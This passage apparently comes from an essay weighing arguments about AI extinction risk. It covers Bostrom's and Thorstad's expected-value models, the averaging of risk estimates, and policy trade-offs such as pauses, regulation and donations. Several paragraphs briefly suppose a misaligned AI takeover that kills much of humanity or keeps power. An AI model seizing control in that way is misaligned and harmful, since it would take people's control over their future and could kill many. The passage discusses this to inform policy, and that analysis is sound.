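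Ord and colleagues consider the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't somehow destroy the world, but nobody can suggest how it would, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. They don't cancel as neatly for AI, because people have described in some detail how it could cause extinction. But delaying advanced AI also carries risk, because it might help people prevent a pandemic or some other disaster.

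*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people give for AI disasters are very far from tiny. This is a good answer for estimates of 1% or 10%. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the chance that an asteroid more than a kilometre wide will hit the Earth in the next hundred years is about 1 in 120,000, and governments spend a good deal of money studying asteroids. A 0.01% chance of extinction from AI would be 12 times as high, and a 1% chance 1,200 times as high.

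The objection is much stronger against arguments that rely on tiny changes in risk. Bostrom calculated that if 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, lowering the chance of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives today. This reasoning could make almost any project look worthwhile, since nobody can show that a conference or a research grant didn't lower the risk by that much.

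### Whether a high risk makes prevention less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people matter as much as Bostrom thinks, but still doubts the conclusion. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that people who think humanity is in great danger have less reason to expect it to have a long future, and so should expect less benefit from protecting it.

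In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and humanity has the same chance, *r*, of going extinct in each century. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%.

If every century has value *v* and a constant extinction risk *r*, surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of all later ones. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.01*v*/*r*. That is 5% of a century's value if the risk is 20% and 50% if it is 2%, so someone who believes the risk is 20% should value the same reduction a tenth as much as someone who believes it is 2%.

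Even very ambitious projects can have modest benefits in this model. Cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in every century from now on would be worth only five-ninths as much as one century. Thorstad also tries models in which later centuries are more valuable than this one. Prevention is worth more in those models, but a high risk still reduces its value.

The main way to avoid this conclusion is to accept what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000 centuries, and lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 100 centuries. If the risk stayed at 20% in every century, the same reduction would be worth only a twentieth of a century. If the 20% risk lasts for five centuries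 before falling, the reduction is worth about 41 centuries. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported. It is easier to believe about AI than about nuclear weapons if most of the danger comes from a single transition to superintelligence, but a world with superintelligent AI might also contain new weapons and new conflicts.

Thorstad (2023) objects to Bostrom's calculation more directly in another paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Bostrom's tiny reduction is in the total risk over the billion years that people might live on Earth. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century would have to fall to about two in a million. That is about 100,000 times lower than a starting risk of 20%, and people today have little control over most of those centuries.

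The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Saving people from an engineered pandemic achieves less if something else is likely to kill their descendants soon afterwards. One study estimated that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would cost between 13 cents and $5 for each year of life saved, using the most favourable of its three models. With a total extinction risk of 20% per century, Thorstad puts the cost at $50 to $200. When he also assumes that the spending lowers only this century's risk, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. He compares this with roughly $100 for the best global health charities. This criticism matters less for AI safety if AI is itself the largest danger, because other risks would then cancel less of the benefit.

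*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the case for protecting the future doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. It quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it "would seem overconfident" to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. It also argues that the average risk could be much lower than the 0.1% a year that the economist Nicholas Stern used, citing another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high.

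Someone who finds both economists equally credible should average the chances of survival their rates imply, not the rates themselves. Humanity has about a 0.005% chance of lasting 10,000 years at Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, and a 37% chance at Ng's rate of 0.01%. The average chance is about 18%, which corresponds to a steady risk of 0.017% a year. That is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's, because humanity is very unlikely to last that long unless Ng is right.

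Thorstad's argument has less force against someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Lowering this century's risk of extinction by one percentage point would prevent 82 million expected deaths whether humanity went on to last a thousand years or a billion.

### Guesswork and present harms

Another complaint is that multiplying guesses makes them look like measurements. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century comes from his judgements about many separate risks. He says he is aiming only for the right order of magnitude, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks it is reasonable to see some guesswork in the number. Researchers of human extinction "must fumble in the dark", ÓhÉigeartaigh says, because they deal with very rare events, unprecedented developments and dangers that interact.

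Errors also build up when probabilities are multiplied. If a forecaster multiplies three probabilities, and each could be three times too high or too low, the result could be 27 times too high or too low. Reporting such a result as 1.1% rather than "around 1%" suggests more precision than anyone has.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* answers with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning against the launch, but NASA still had to decide whether to go ahead. In such cases people have to use imprecise and disputed judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to use rough numbers when no better ones exist, but a policy that makes sense at 1.1% and not at 0.9% requires more precision than those numbers have.

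Critics also say that a focus on the whole of humanity, or on people who may never exist, can draw attention as well as money away from catastrophes already affecting people, particularly marginalised and Indigenous peoples. A politician who warns about extinction in 2040 may find it easier to ignore a welfare system that wrongly cuts off payments this year.

The two kinds of work overlap somewhat. Saeri and colleagues point out that a single AI model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so safeguards in the model could reduce several dangers at once. When they asked all their experts to choose the three risks that worried them most, the answers were widely spread. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by the concentration of power with 24% and disinformation with 22%. But a test for whether an AI would try to take over does little to help someone who has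 lost a job to automation, and researchers' time is limited.

### What changes in practice

Much of what governments and companies could do makes sense across a wide range of estimates of the death toll. Greenblatt says in his essay for Redwood Research that it probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much whether a misaligned AI takeover would kill 25% of people on average or 90%. If a takeover is 10% likely, a 25% death rate means 205 million expected deaths and a 90% rate means 738 million. Either number would justify a great deal of work to prevent a takeover, in which people would also lose control of their future.

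Vermeer, who led RAND's study, doubts that AI could easily kill everyone but still supports AI safety research. He writes in Scientific American that the same precautions reduce lesser harms that are more certain to happen. He would also cut the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve the monitoring of new diseases, all of which would help even if AI turned out to be harmless.

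The Delphi experts' estimates support strong regulation even if extinction is left out of the argument. Saeri and colleagues say that under many risk-management frameworks, a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be "intolerable" and safeguards would probably be mandatory. Most of the risks in their study reached that level, though $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe. The experts also thought that AI developers and governments had the most responsibility for preventing harm, while users and the public were the most exposed to it. Saeri and colleagues doubt that voluntary action will be enough, because a company that slows down for safety bears the cost itself while everyone shares the benefit.

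Some decisions do depend on how likely extinction is, such as whether to stop developing more powerful AI for a time. Vermeer rejects shutting AI down, saying this makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits. That isn't quite right, because someone can value the benefits highly and still think they aren't worth a 5% chance of extinction. A temporary pause would also only delay the benefits.

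Suppose a ten-year pause would halve the chance of extinction but cause 20 million deaths because new medicines would arrive later. Halving a 0.1% risk would save about 4 million expected lives, so the pause would do more harm than good. Halving a 1.1% risk would save about 45 million, which outweighs the deaths from the delay. The break-even risk is about 0.5%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a correction from 0.1% to 1.1% could matter even though both figures sound small.

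Whether AI-caused harm would be fatal to humanity also affects whether people can rely on learning from mistakes. Courts can make a company pay after an accident, and insurers can raise its premiums, but neither would help after extinction. People who expect AI disasters to be limited may be content with these methods for most systems, while those who think the first major failure could cause extinction will want companies to prove that a system is safe before they train it.

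Governments would also divide their money differently. Food stores, isolated refuges and hand-operated water pumps could save many lives if an AI disaster ended and left survivors. They would do little against a hostile AI that remained in power, so a government that feared this most would spend more on preventing a takeover. These supplies and refuges could still save lives if an early takeover attempt failed.

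Donors have to compare causes more directly. Thorstad cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. If $1 billion of AI safety research lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, it would save 82,000 expected lives at about $12,000 each, so bed nets would save more lives per dollar. If it lowered the chance by 1 in 10,000, the cost would fall to about $1,200 per life. A donor therefore needs to know how much the research would reduce the risk, which people understand even less well than the size of the risk.

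The probability of extinction matters most for drastic measures. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the concern that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify pre-emptive military attacks or authoritarian rule. A government that put the chance of extinction at 50% might consider bombing a rival's data centres. The same attack would be very hard to justify if the chance were 0.1%, because it could start a war between nuclear powers, which could itself kill billions of people.
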